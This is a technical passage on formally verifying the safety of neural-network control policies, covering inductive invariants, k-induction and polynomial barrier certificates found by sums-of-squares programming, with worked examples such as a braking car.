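Their method extends a standard algorithm with two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the future reward of an action. Ordinary training passes one state at a time through the actor. Set-based training replaces the state with a zonotope that contains every state within ε of it in each variable, then computes a zonotope that encloses all the actor's outputs for those states. The environment receives the action at the centre of this second zonotope. Training adjusts the weights to raise the critic's estimate for this action and to reduce the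 width of the action set. The width is twice the sum of the absolute values of the generators, and the penalty is proportional to its logarithm. A variant also penalises the width of the critic's output.

The usual alternative to set-based training is adversarial training, which exposes the policy to individual perturbations selected by an attack algorithm. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues, adversarially trained policies performed better than ordinary policies under the attacks used in training, but their verified worst-case reward was no better. Set-based training produced policies that remained verifiable under perturbations up to nine times larger.

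The difference is clearest in a navigation task, where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 130 and 21 seconds. JuliaReach and a fourth tool, NNV, could not verify the ordinary policy but verified the set-trained one in 4.5 seconds and about 32 minutes, respectively. Members of the same group develop CORA and used it to implement the training, so CORA's two-hundredfold speedup may partly reflect a good match between the tool and the training. CROWN-Reach relies on different methods, so its sixfold speedup is better evidence that the set-trained policy itself is easier to analyse. The 2026 competition included both kinds of policy for this task, and CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 boxes for the ordinary policy and 25 for the set-trained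 one.

On the navigation task, ten rounds of set-based training took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, and 12.4 seconds with the variant that also sends sets through the critic. The policies can be overcautious; one that controls the height of a quadrotor reaches its target more slowly than the ordinary policy. The networks are small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, no available tool could verify the closed loop, so Wendl and colleagues could only test the policy against attacks. Set-based training makes a proof more likely, but the developer still has to run a verifier afterwards.

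*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) addresses the length of the horizon by training a policy to be verifiably safe for K steps and gradually raising K during training. The method is for systems whose dynamics are given by a neural network. The proof covers only those K steps.

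## Inductive invariants as proofs for unlimited time

An inductive invariant proves safety without any limit on the number of steps. Instead of following the system through time, the verifier needs a set of states I that meets three conditions:

1. I contains every state in S0.
2. I contains no state in Su.
3. If s is in I and s′ can follow s in the closed loop, then s′ is in I.

These conditions imply safety by induction on time. At time 0 the state is in S0, so it is in I by the first condition. If the state at time t is in I, then by the third condition so is the state at time t + 1. Every state of the trajectory is therefore in I, and by the second condition none of them is unsafe. The third condition must hold for every admissible disturbance, so the proof covers every admissible sequence of disturbances.

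An SMT solver can check each condition by looking for a violation. It searches for a state in S0 that is not in I, for a state in both I and Su, and for a step that starts in I and ends outside it. If all three searches return "unsat", the proof is complete. The third search involves a single pass through the policy, whereas ten seconds of cart-pole motion took 500 passes. Finding I is usually harder than checking it.

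Any two of the three conditions are easy to meet without the third. The empty set contains no unsafe state, and no step leaves it, but it does not contain S0. The set of all states contains S0, and no step leaves it, but it also contains Su. The set of all states outside Su contains no unsafe state, and it contains S0 whenever S0 and Su do not overlap, but the system can usually leave it in one step.

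### True properties that are not inductive

Suppose the car always brakes. From every start in S0 it stops at least five metres from the wall, so x ≥ 0 holds at every time on every trajectory. This property is true but not inductive, because the state (1, 6) satisfies x ≥ 0 and one step of braking leads to (−4, 5), which does not.

No trajectory from S0 visits (1, 6), because a braking car can have a speed of 6 only at the start, when it is at least 20 metres away. But the third condition applies to every state in the candidate set, whether or not the system can reach it. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a loop counter that is always positive when the program runs. An inductive proof must also cover negative values unless the property excludes them. A step like the one from (1, 6) is called a counterexample to induction. It shows that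 the candidate set is not inductive, but not that the car can crash.

The remedy is to strengthen the property until it excludes such states. A car that brakes from speed v travels v − 1 metres in the next step, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. Its stopping distance is the sum of these numbers, v(v − 1)/2, so the natural candidate is

x ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 6 this requires 15 metres, which excludes (1, 6). The three conditions can be checked by hand:

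- In S0 the speed is at most 6, so the car needs at most 15 metres, and it has at least 20.
- For whole speeds from 0 upwards, v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, so every state in the set has x ≥ 0 and is outside Su.
- If v = 0, braking changes nothing. If v ≥ 1, the next speed is v − 1 and the next distance is x − (v − 1), which is at least v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2. This is the stopping distance at speed v − 1, so the next state is in the set.

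The second check depends on the speeds being whole numbers. If the user declared v to be a real number, the solver would return a violation such as v = 0.5 and x = −0.1, where the required distance is −0.125. Adding x ≥ 0 to the formula would remove this violation.

Adding a true fact to a property does not always make it inductive. The speed of a braking car never exceeds 6, and v ≤ 6 is inductive by itself, but "x ≥ 0 and v ≤ 6" is not inductive because it still allows the state (1, 6). The proof needs a relation between distance and speed. Sometimes facts are inductive only in combination. *Understanding IC3* describes a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeatedly replaces both numbers by their sum. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, because the other number might be negative. Together they are inductive, so whoever writes the proof has to think of both at once.

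Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) say in *Closure Certificates* that this kind of strengthening takes "human ingenuity". Barrier functions automate part of the work by fixing the form of the invariant and using a solver to find its parameters.

### The smallest and the largest invariant

An inductive invariant contains every initial state and every state that can follow one it contains, so it contains the whole reachable set. If the policy is safe, the reachable set itself meets all three conditions and is therefore the smallest invariant. But according to *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017), the reachable set is in general very complex, so tools look for an invariant in a restricted class of simpler sets.

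For the braking car, the reachable set happens to have a short description. It consists of the states with v ≤ 6 and

x ≥ 5 + v(v − 1)/2.

The invariant x ≥ v(v − 1)/2 is larger. It contains (0, 0) and (21, 7), which no trajectory from S0 visits. It is the largest invariant for this policy because it contains every state from which the braking car avoids the wall. Any other invariant lies between these two sets.

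The gap between the two sets makes simple invariants possible. Here the gap is five metres at each speed up to 6. If the user moved the nearest start from 20 metres to 15, the two sets would coincide at these speeds, and an invariant would have to follow the stopping distance exactly. A policy that is safe by a wide margin is therefore likely to be easier to certify than one that barely avoids the unsafe set.

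### An invariant belongs to a policy

The third condition refers to the closed loop, so a set that is an invariant under one policy may not be an invariant under another. Suppose the car always coasts (a = 0 in every state). The set x ≥ v(v − 1)/2 is then not an invariant, because it contains (0, 1), and a coasting car moves from there to (−1, 1), which is outside the set. A coasting car stays safe only if it starts with v = 0 and is not already past the wall, since at any positive speed it eventually hits the wall. S0 contains moving cars, for example (20, 1), which crashes at the 21st step. The coasting policy therefore has no inductive invariant for this initial set.

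The original policy also leaves the set when it accelerates from (10, 4) to (5, 5). Similarly, Zhu and colleagues warn that a safety proof for their simple program does not carry over to the network from which they derived it, because the network may choose actions that the program never would.

A controlled invariant set depends on the available actions but not on a particular policy. In each of its states, at least one action must keep the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) define two kinds of safety for a system with inputs. If the inputs are disturbances, the system must stay safe for every input sequence, but if they are control actions, each initial state needs only one input sequence that keeps the system safe.

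The set x ≥ v(v − 1)/2 is a controlled invariant set for the car because braking always keeps the car inside. It does not matter that other actions sometimes lead out of it. Turning a controlled invariant set into a proof requires a policy that, in every state of the set, chooses an action that keeps the system in the set. The set is then closed under that policy, and it is an inductive invariant if it also contains S0 and excludes Su. There is a largest controlled invariant set outside Su, and it contains exactly the states from which some policy can stay safe.

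An invariant also depends on S0 and Su, the two sets that the user defines. It stays valid if either set shrinks or the bounds on the disturbance tighten, but enlarging any of them can invalidate it. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the pendulum's limits from 90 to 30, the new unsafe set overlapped the old invariant, so they had to find a smaller invariant and build a new shield.

### What it means when the search fails

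A closed loop is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant. When the loop is safe, its reachable set is one such invariant. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) derives this equivalence from a general theorem about fixed points. Failing to find an invariant does not prove that a policy is unsafe, because a search covers only the sets that the chosen language can describe, such as boxes, polyhedra or polynomial inequalities of a certain degree.

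Even for the braking car, whose policy is safe, no box can serve as the invariant. Any box that contains S0 and avoids Su must include speed 6 and have a minimum distance L between 0 and 20. From (L, 6) the car moves to (L − 5, 5), which is outside the box because it is closer to the wall than L. A search restricted to boxes would therefore fail however long it ran.

Three linear inequalities and a speed limit are enough:

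x ≥ v, x ≥ 3v − 4, x ≥ 5v − 12 and v ≤ 6.

The table gives the least distance that these inequalities allow at each speed, and what happens when the car brakes from there.

| Speed | Least distance allowed | Distance after one step | Least distance allowed at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
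| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is never smaller than the fourth, so the car stays inside the set. A car that starts farther away keeps the same extra distance after the step. The set also contains S0, since the largest distance the set requires is 18 metres, and it contains no state with x < 0.

This works because S0 limits the speed. Suppose it instead allowed any starting speed at which the car had room to stop. The braking policy would still be safe, but no finite list of linear inequalities could describe an invariant. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance required by such a list grows only linearly. At high enough speeds, the inequalities would admit states from which the car crashes. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (2018) gives a similar example of a safe program that no invariant in linear integer arithmetic can prove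 safe.

An algorithm also cannot always determine whether the chosen language contains a suitable invariant. For convex polyhedra, the question is decidable if the number of faces has an upper limit, as Monniaux (2022) explains in *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view*. He had tried to prove that no algorithm exists when the number is unlimited, but reported that he had not yet succeeded. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (2026) now proves this for programs that use only linear arithmetic on integers or rational numbers. The proof uses two-counter machines, which Schilling and Zimmermann also used for neural policies. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019) had already shown that the question is undecidable for semilinear sets, which are finite unions of polyhedra.

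Practical tools therefore rely on heuristics, which may miss an invariant that the language can express. When a search fails, the user cannot tell whether the policy is unsafe, the language is too weak or the tool missed an invariant. Before replacing the policy, it makes sense to look for a trajectory from S0 into Su and to try a richer language.

For some systems, invariants from a restricted language are enough to prove safety whenever the system is safe. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which the transition rule preserves an ordering of the states. The braking car is an example, because if one car is at least as close to the wall as another and at least as fast, it still is after both brake for a step. The unsafe set also respects the ordering, since an unsafe car remains unsafe if it is moved closer to the wall. Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe if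 and only if it has a certificate that respects the ordering. For the car, this certificate is an invariant that, if it contains a state, also contains every state that is at least as far from the wall and no faster. The set x ≥ v(v − 1)/2 has this form.

A search can still fail to find the certificate that the theorem guarantees exists. A learned policy may also break the ordering, as even the car's original policy does. From (10, 4) the car accelerates to (5, 5), but from (9, 4), which is closer to the wall, it brakes and reaches (6, 3).

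### k-induction

Sometimes a simple property that is not inductive becomes provable if the verifier may assume more than one safe state before each step. This method is called k-induction. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described it for digital circuits. To prove that a property P always holds, the verifier chooses a number k and checks two cases:

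- Base case: P holds in the first k states of every trajectory from S0.
- Step case: whenever P holds in k successive states, it also holds in the next state.

Suppose both cases succeed but P fails, and let t be the first time it fails. The base case implies that t is at least k, so P holds in each of the k states before time t. The step case then implies that P holds at time t, a contradiction. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

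*Software Verification Using k-Induction* (Donaldson, Haller and colleagues) gives a small example in which a program sets a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, then repeatedly rotates the values from (a, b, c) to (b, c, a). The property to prove is that a and b are never equal. Ordinary induction fails because of states like (1, 2, 2), which satisfies the property but leads to (2, 2, 1). With k = 2, the step case still fails, because (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both satisfy the property but the next state is (1, 1, 2). With k = 3, the step case succeeds, because the state after (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) is (a, b, c) again, where the property is already assumed to hold. The base case holds because the first three states, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), all satisfy the property.

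For the braking car, the property x ≥ 0 is not k-inductive for any k, because a car that is fast enough can pass through any number of states in front of the wall and still hit it in the next step. This is common in software too, according to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), and the usual remedy is to add an auxiliary invariant. For the car, adding the speed limit v ≤ 6 is enough when k = 6. The step case for "x ≥ 0 and v ≤ 6" then succeeds, because a car that starts no faster than 6 has stopped after six steps of braking. With k = 5 it fails, because the car can pass through (14, 6), (9, 5), (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2) before it reaches (−1, 1). The base case for k = 6 also holds, since a car from S0 stays at least five metres from the wall in its first six states.

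The proof with k = 6 implicitly defines an ordinary invariant, even though it does not use the formula for the stopping distance. In general, if P is k-inductive and excludes Su, the set of states from which P holds now and for the next k − 1 steps, whatever the disturbance does, is an inductive invariant. In the rotation example, this set consists of the states where a, b and c are all different, and for the car, it consists of the states with v ≤ 6 and x ≥ v(v − 1)/2. So k-induction cannot prove the safety of any system that lacks an ordinary invariant. Its advantage is that the user can state a simpler property. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) points out that the corresponding ordinary invariant is often much more complex. However, the check is harder because the formula contains k copies of the policy.

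*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies the method to neural policies for computer networks. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, first looks for a violation within k steps of an initial state, which would disprove the property. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with k-induction. If that also fails, it increases k by one and starts again, until it reaches a time limit. The property may still hold when the induction step fails, because the sequence that the solver finds may begin in a state that the system never reaches.

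Amir and colleagues tested their method on Aurora, among other policies. Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet, using a network with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. They proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. To prove such a property, the solver only has to rule out k successive states without the desired action, starting from any state. The proof therefore also shows that the desired change comes within k successive decisions. The first proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, even for such a small network.

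k-induction was less successful on a learned policy for docking a spacecraft. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports attempts to prove that the spacecraft reaches the docking region, using properties such as a steadily decreasing distance. These properties often failed near the target, where the spacecraft has to make elaborate manoeuvres and may not get closer for a while. A larger k might cover such a manoeuvre, but the network verifier can handle only small values.

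Sheeran and colleagues made the method complete for finite systems by requiring all states in the sequence to be different. Without this restriction, the step case can fail for every k, because a system may cycle through unreachable safe states any number of times before it enters an unsafe one. A finite system has a longest sequence without repetition, so once k exceeds the length of that sequence, the step case must succeed. Most of the circuits they tried needed only a small k. The guarantee does not cover a pendulum or a car, whose trajectories can pass through infinitely many different states.

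## Finding an invariant as a polynomial barrier certificate

Boxes are too weak a language for describing an invariant even for a braking car. Polynomial inequalities are a richer one. A polynomial adds up products of state variables, each with a coefficient, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term. The search is for a polynomial E such that the states with E(s) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. Zhu and colleagues require three things of E:

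1. E(s) > 0 for every s in Su.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S0.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from s to s′ in the closed loop.

A polynomial that meets these conditions is a barrier certificate. E starts at or below zero on every trajectory and never rises, so no trajectory can reach the unsafe set, where E is positive.

A system with one state variable x follows the update rule x′ = 0.5x. Its initial set is |x| ≤ 1 and its unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2. The polynomial E = x² − 1 is at most 0 on the initial set and at least 3 on the unsafe set. One step changes E by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is never positive, so the set where E ≤ 0, the interval |x| ≤ 1, is an invariant.

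### Two versions of the step condition

The third condition asks for more than an invariant needs. For the set of states with E(s) ≤ 0 to be closed, it's enough that

E(s) ≤ 0 implies E(s′) ≤ 0.

Under this weaker condition, E may rise from −8 to −3 in one step, because the state is still inside the set. The condition does not restrict transitions from states outside the set.

The stronger condition can exclude an invariant only because E has to be a polynomial. If E could be any function, we could let it be 0 inside the invariant and 1 outside. No step leads from inside to outside, so E would never rise. But this function is discontinuous at the edge of the invariant, so it isn't a polynomial.

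What the user gets in return is an easier search. Zhu and colleagues write the unknown certificate as a template

E(s) = c0·b0(s) + c1·b1(s) + … + cp·bp(s)

where each b is a fixed product of state variables, such as η²ω for the pendulum, and the coefficients c are unknown. For any particular step, s and s′ are known, so E(s′) − E(s) is a sum of unknown coefficients times known numbers. Each step thus gives one linear inequality in the coefficients, and so does each initial or unsafe state. The solutions of any collection of linear inequalities form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid. (The shape of E itself need not be convex.) A solver can search a convex set efficiently because it has no dead ends where every small change makes things worse although a solution exists elsewhere.

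The weaker condition doesn't have this property. Suppose one candidate has the value 1 at s and 3 at s′, and another has −3 at s and −1 at s′. Both satisfy the weaker condition, the first because the condition doesn't apply when E(s) is positive. Their average is −1 at s and 1 at s′, which violates the condition.

Convexity is also useful in theory. The thesis *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* uses it to prove a converse theorem, which states that if a system is safe, a certificate exists.

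### A fixed factor λ

Between the two versions lies the condition

E(s′) ≤ λ·E(s)

with a fixed number λ ≥ 0. If E(s) is at most 0, then so is λ·E(s), and so is E(s′). The condition therefore implies the weaker one for every such λ, and it is still linear in the coefficients. With λ = 1 it is the stronger condition again. With λ = 0.5, E may rise from −8 to −4 inside the invariant, but outside it has to fall by at least half at every step. A smaller λ therefore allows more inside the invariant and less outside. In the example above, E = x² − 1 satisfies the condition for any λ from 0.25 to 1.

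The choice of λ can decide whether a certificate exists. Add a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5 to the example, so that x′ = 0.5x + d. The interval |x| ≤ 1 is still an invariant, but with λ = 1 no polynomial of any degree can prove the system safe. From 0, a suitable sequence of disturbances can bring the state to any point strictly between −1 and 1, and from each of these points one step can bring it back to 0. Since E can't rise on the way out or on the way back, it has the same value at all of them. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it can't separate S0 from Su. With λ = 0.5, the old certificate E = x² − 1 works, because

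0.5·E(x) − E(x′) = (0.5x − d)² + 2·(0.25 − d²)

and neither term on the right is negative while d stays within its bounds.

Zhu and colleagues state their condition with λ = 1 and report a certificate for lane keeping, where road curvature is a disturbance. Perhaps this disturbance can't move the car back and forth so freely, or perhaps their software uses a looser condition than the published one.

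### The continuous-time form

A system that obeys a differential equation ds/dt = f(s) has no next state. The condition then concerns the rate at which E changes along a trajectory, known as the Lie derivative:

LE(s) = ∂E/∂s1 · f1(s) + … + ∂E/∂sn · fn(s).

This is also linear in the coefficients of E. The counterpart of the stronger condition is LE(s) ≤ 0. Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, use LE(s) ≤ λ·E(s) with a fixed λ. They show that E at time t is then at most its initial value times e^(λt), so it can't become positive. λ may be negative, because e^(λt) is positive for any λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the older condition, LE(s) ≤ 0.

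Kong and colleagues tested both conditions on a system with two variables, using templates of every degree from 2 to 10. The older condition produced a certificate only at degree 4. With λ at −1/8, −1/4 or −1, the search succeeded at all nine degrees, in less than two seconds each time. In a second example, a controller switches on to keep a variable from growing too large. With λ = −1/5, they proved that the variable stays below 3.2 in absolute value while the controller is on, whereas the older condition gave no certificate for this bound. They recommend keeping λ between −1 and 0 because strongly negative values caused numerical problems in the solver.

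This second example is a hybrid system, which flows continuously but can also jump between modes. For the jumps, Kong and colleagues use the discrete condition with a fixed non-negative factor. They usually set this factor to 1, or to 0 when the state after the jump doesn't depend on the state before it.

The continuous-time condition can be weaker still. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires the Lie derivative of a neural network certificate to be negative only where E = 0. A continuous trajectory has to pass through E = 0 to leave the invariant, so checking the condition on that boundary is enough. This reasoning fails in discrete time, because a single step can take E from −3 to 2. The boundary condition is also not convex, since the boundary moves when the coefficients change.

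### Sums of squares

Although the problem is convex, its conditions cover infinitely many states, so they amount to infinitely many linear inequalities. A solver needs a finite way to establish that a polynomial is nowhere negative, and one way is to write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials.

Consider p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. Let m be the column of products (1, x, x²), and look for a symmetric matrix W with

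p(x) = mᵀWm.

Comparing coefficients fixes most of W. The one free choice concerns the coefficient −1 of x², which has to equal the middle entry of W plus twice the top right entry. Choosing −1 for the middle entry and 0 for the corner reproduces p but tells us nothing about its sign. Choosing 1 and −1 gives

| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **x** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **x²** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

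This matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀWv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For any such matrix, vᵀWv can be written as a sum of squares, and here this gives p(x) = (x² − 1)² + x². A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a positive semidefinite W. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, and the equations relating W to the polynomial's coefficients are linear. Finding W is therefore a semidefinite program, a standard convex problem with fast solvers.

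The method can miss a polynomial that is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The classic example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

Most of the barrier conditions apply only on a certain set, such as S0. Suppose p has to be non-negative only where another polynomial g is non-negative. The solver then looks for a multiplier σ, itself a sum of squares, such that p − σ·g is also a sum of squares. Wherever g ≥ 0, it follows that p ≥ σ·g ≥ 0. Elsewhere p may be negative. In the example with x′ = 0.5x, the initial set is where 1 − x² ≥ 0 and the unsafe set is where x² − 4 ≥ 0. The certificate E = x² − 1 passes all three tests, and the multiplier is 1 in both of the tests that need one:

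- On Su, E = 1·(x² − 4) + 3, so E is at least 3 there.
- On S0, −E = 1·(1 − x²) + 0.
- For the step, E(x) − E(x′) = 0.75x², which is a square.

A solver would start from the template E = c2x² + c1x + c0. E decreases by 0.75c2x² + 0.5c1x in one step. The matrix of this expression must be positive semidefinite, and its diagonal entry for the constant term is 0, so the rest of that row must also be 0, which gives c1 = 0. The other two conditions then require −4c2 < c0 ≤ −c2. With c2 = 1, the valid certificates are x² − c for 1 ≤ c < 4, and the average of any two is also valid.

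The pendulum's unsafe set is everything outside a square, which is the union of four half-planes. The condition on Su therefore splits into one condition per half-plane, each with its own multiplier.

By Putinar's theorem, suitable multipliers exist for every polynomial that is strictly positive on a closed, bounded set, provided the polynomial inequalities defining the set meet a technical requirement. Two papers build on this approach for systems with random disturbances. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) uses the theorem to show that raising the degree step by step eventually certifies every strictly positive constraint. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) shows that if some continuous function satisfies its barrier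 conditions strictly, then a polynomial does too.

The bound on the multipliers' degree grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the degree at which the theorem guarantees success may be too high to reach in practice. The theorem also requires the conditions to hold strictly. Most controllers aim to hold the system at an equilibrium, a state that is its own successor. E(s′) − E(s) is 0 there, so with λ = 1 the step condition can't hold strictly and the theorem doesn't apply. With λ below 1, the margin at an equilibrium is (λ − 1)·E(s), which is positive if the equilibrium lies properly inside the invariant. This is another reason to try values of λ other than 1.

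### Templates that are too weak

A certificate may exist even if the template contains none. In the example with x′ = 0.5x, a template of degree 1 can't work under any version of the step condition. The set where c1x + c0 ≤ 0 is a half-line, the whole line or empty, so if it contains S0, it extends without limit in at least one direction and intersects Su.

The braking car shows the same problem with two variables. Try the linear template

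E = αv − x + β

and require the step condition only at speeds up to 6. Braking from speed v reduces the speed by 1 and the distance by v − 1, so E changes by −α + v − 1. At v = 6 this is at most 0 only if α ≥ 5. Next, the state (−1, 0) is unsafe, and E there is 1 + β, so β has to be above −1. But at the permitted start (20, 6),

E = 6α − 20 + β ≥ 10 + β > 9

and E should be at most 0 there. No choice of α and β satisfies all the conditions. The weaker step condition wouldn't help, since a single sloping line would still need to be steep enough for a car at speed 6.

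Raising the degree to two is enough. Let E = v(v − 1)/2 − x, so that E ≤ 0 describes the braking car's invariant x ≥ v(v − 1)/2. That set contains S0 and excludes Su, so E ≤ 0 on S0 and E > 0 on Su, as required. Each braking step reduces the stopping distance and the distance to the wall by the same amount, so E doesn't change.

This argument uses the fact that speeds are whole numbers, which a sum-of-squares solver can't take into account. For real speeds between 0 and 1, the car stops without moving further, and E rises slightly. Redefining E as v²/2 − x avoids this problem. It falls by 1/2 in every step from a speed of at least 1, and by v²/2 from a lower speed. The new polynomial requires 18 metres at speed 6 instead of 15, but it is still negative on S0, where it is at most 18 − 20 = −2.

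Zhu and colleagues ran their method with templates of degree 2, 4 and 8 on three benchmarks. These were a pendulum (2 state variables), self-driving (4) and an 8-car platoon (16), in which the cars drive in a column and must keep safe distances from one another. For each degree, the number of state variables determines the number of coefficients in the table below. An intervention is a time step at which the shield built from the certificate overrides the network, and the last column gives the running time the shield adds.

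| Benchmark | Degree | Coefficients | Verification time | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 2 | 15 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 70 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
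| 8-car platoon | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | 735,471 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |

The pendulum at degree 2 and the platoon at degree 8 probably failed for different reasons. A semidefinite program with six unknown coefficients takes a fraction of a second to solve, so the pendulum's two hours must have gone on more than one. When a search fails, the method of Zhu and colleagues tries another policy on a smaller part of the initial set, and it presumably kept doing so because the degree-2 template was too weak. The platoon's template at degree 8 has three quarters of a million coefficients, so a solver may not finish even one attempt.

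Higher-degree polynomials led to fewer interventions because the invariant can follow the true safe region more closely. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 removed 24 per cent of the interventions for the pendulum but only 4 per cent for self-driving, where the extra running time almost quadrupled. Zhu and colleagues attribute this increase to the time needed to evaluate a high-degree polynomial at every step. They used degree 4 for all their main experiments, which seems a sensible default for systems of this size.

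The intervention counts in this test don't match those in the paper's main results, although both use degree 4. The main results list 65 interventions for the pendulum, 236 for self-driving and 1,080 for the platoon, while this test lists 40,542, 128,851 and 37,990. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have used different networks or safety limits for the degree test. In a separate experiment with larger networks and altered environments, the pendulum had 8,748 interventions with a heavier rod and self-driving had 108,320 with an added obstacle, so the counts depend heavily on the set-up. The comparison between degrees is probably still sound, but the absolute counts are a poor guide to how often a shield would intervene.

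### When the search is no longer convex

A user can also let the solver choose λ, or replace λ with an unknown polynomial λ(s). Either option admits more certificates, but the condition then contains the product λ(s)·E(s), in which unknown coefficients multiply each other, so the search is no longer convex. Such bilinear problems are NP-hard in general.

If one of the two factors is known, the problem is convex again. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, fix E using a small language model trained on 100,000 pairs of systems and certificates. The model generates a polynomial E for a new system, and a semidefinite solver then searches for the multipliers. On 1,000 test systems, this succeeded in 61.0 per cent of cases and took 1.8 seconds on average. PENBMI, a solver that searches for E and the multipliers together,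 succeeded in 36.4 per cent and took 24.5 seconds. FOSSIL 2.0, which represents the certificate as a neural network, succeeded in 58.7 per cent. It did better than the language model on systems with two or three variables, but worse on those with four or five.

These figures somewhat overstate the language model's ability. Ren and Zhao constructed each system backwards from a certificate and generated the test systems with the same procedure as the training data, but real control problems don't come from that procedure. Every test system has a polynomial certificate by design and is therefore safe, so PENBMI's failures on almost two thirds of them were due to its search or the limit on the degree of its multipliers.

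The dynamics also have to be polynomial, but a pendulum's dynamics contain the sine of the angle. Zhu and colleagues replace such terms with Taylor expansions. The expansion θ − θ³/6 differs from the sine by 0.00004 at 20 degrees and by 0.075 at 90 degrees. A certificate for the approximate system proves nothing about the real one unless the conditions also allow for this error.

In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) avoid approximation error by adding variables. They treat c = cos θ and s = sin θ as two further state variables with the constraint c² + s² = 1. For angular velocity ω, c changes at the rate −sω and s at the rate cω, which are both polynomials. On models of a turning vehicle and a flying robot with several rotors, this exact version certified a larger region than the finest piecewise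 approximation they tried, with less computation. Searching for a policy and certificate together makes the problem bilinear, so they alternate between solving for one and solving for the other, holding the other one fixed each time.

The method is for continuous time and doesn't carry over directly to a controller that acts in steps. With the simple approximation that Zhu and colleagues use, a step of length t changes c² + s² from 1 to 1 + ω²t². Searching for a policy is also harder in discrete time, because the next state s′ depends on the policy, so E(s′) contains powers of the policy's unknown coefficients.

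### Rounding errors

Semidefinite solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the certificate they return satisfies the conditions only approximately. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) reports that their accuracy is usually around 10⁻⁸ but is not guaranteed.

An error of this size can invalidate a proof. In the example with x′ = 0.5x, the coefficient c1 has to be exactly 0. If the solver returns c1 = 0.00000001 instead, the decrease in one step is 0.75x² + 0.000000005x, which is negative for some x just below 0, so E rises there. The system is still safe, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Rounding the coefficients to five decimal places fixes this certificate, but in other cases rounding can produce a wrong answer, so the 2023 paper checks each candidate afterwards with Mathematica, which can do exact algebra.

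Numerical problems can also prevent a search from finding a certificate that exists. In the experiments by Kong and colleagues, the older condition succeeded at degree 4 but failed at every degree from 5 to 10. Templates of higher degree include every polynomial of degree 4, so the same certificate was still available. The solver or the choice of multipliers probably caused the failures. Kong and colleagues test whether each result is a sum of squares, and if it isn't, they delete the terms with very small coefficients and solve again.

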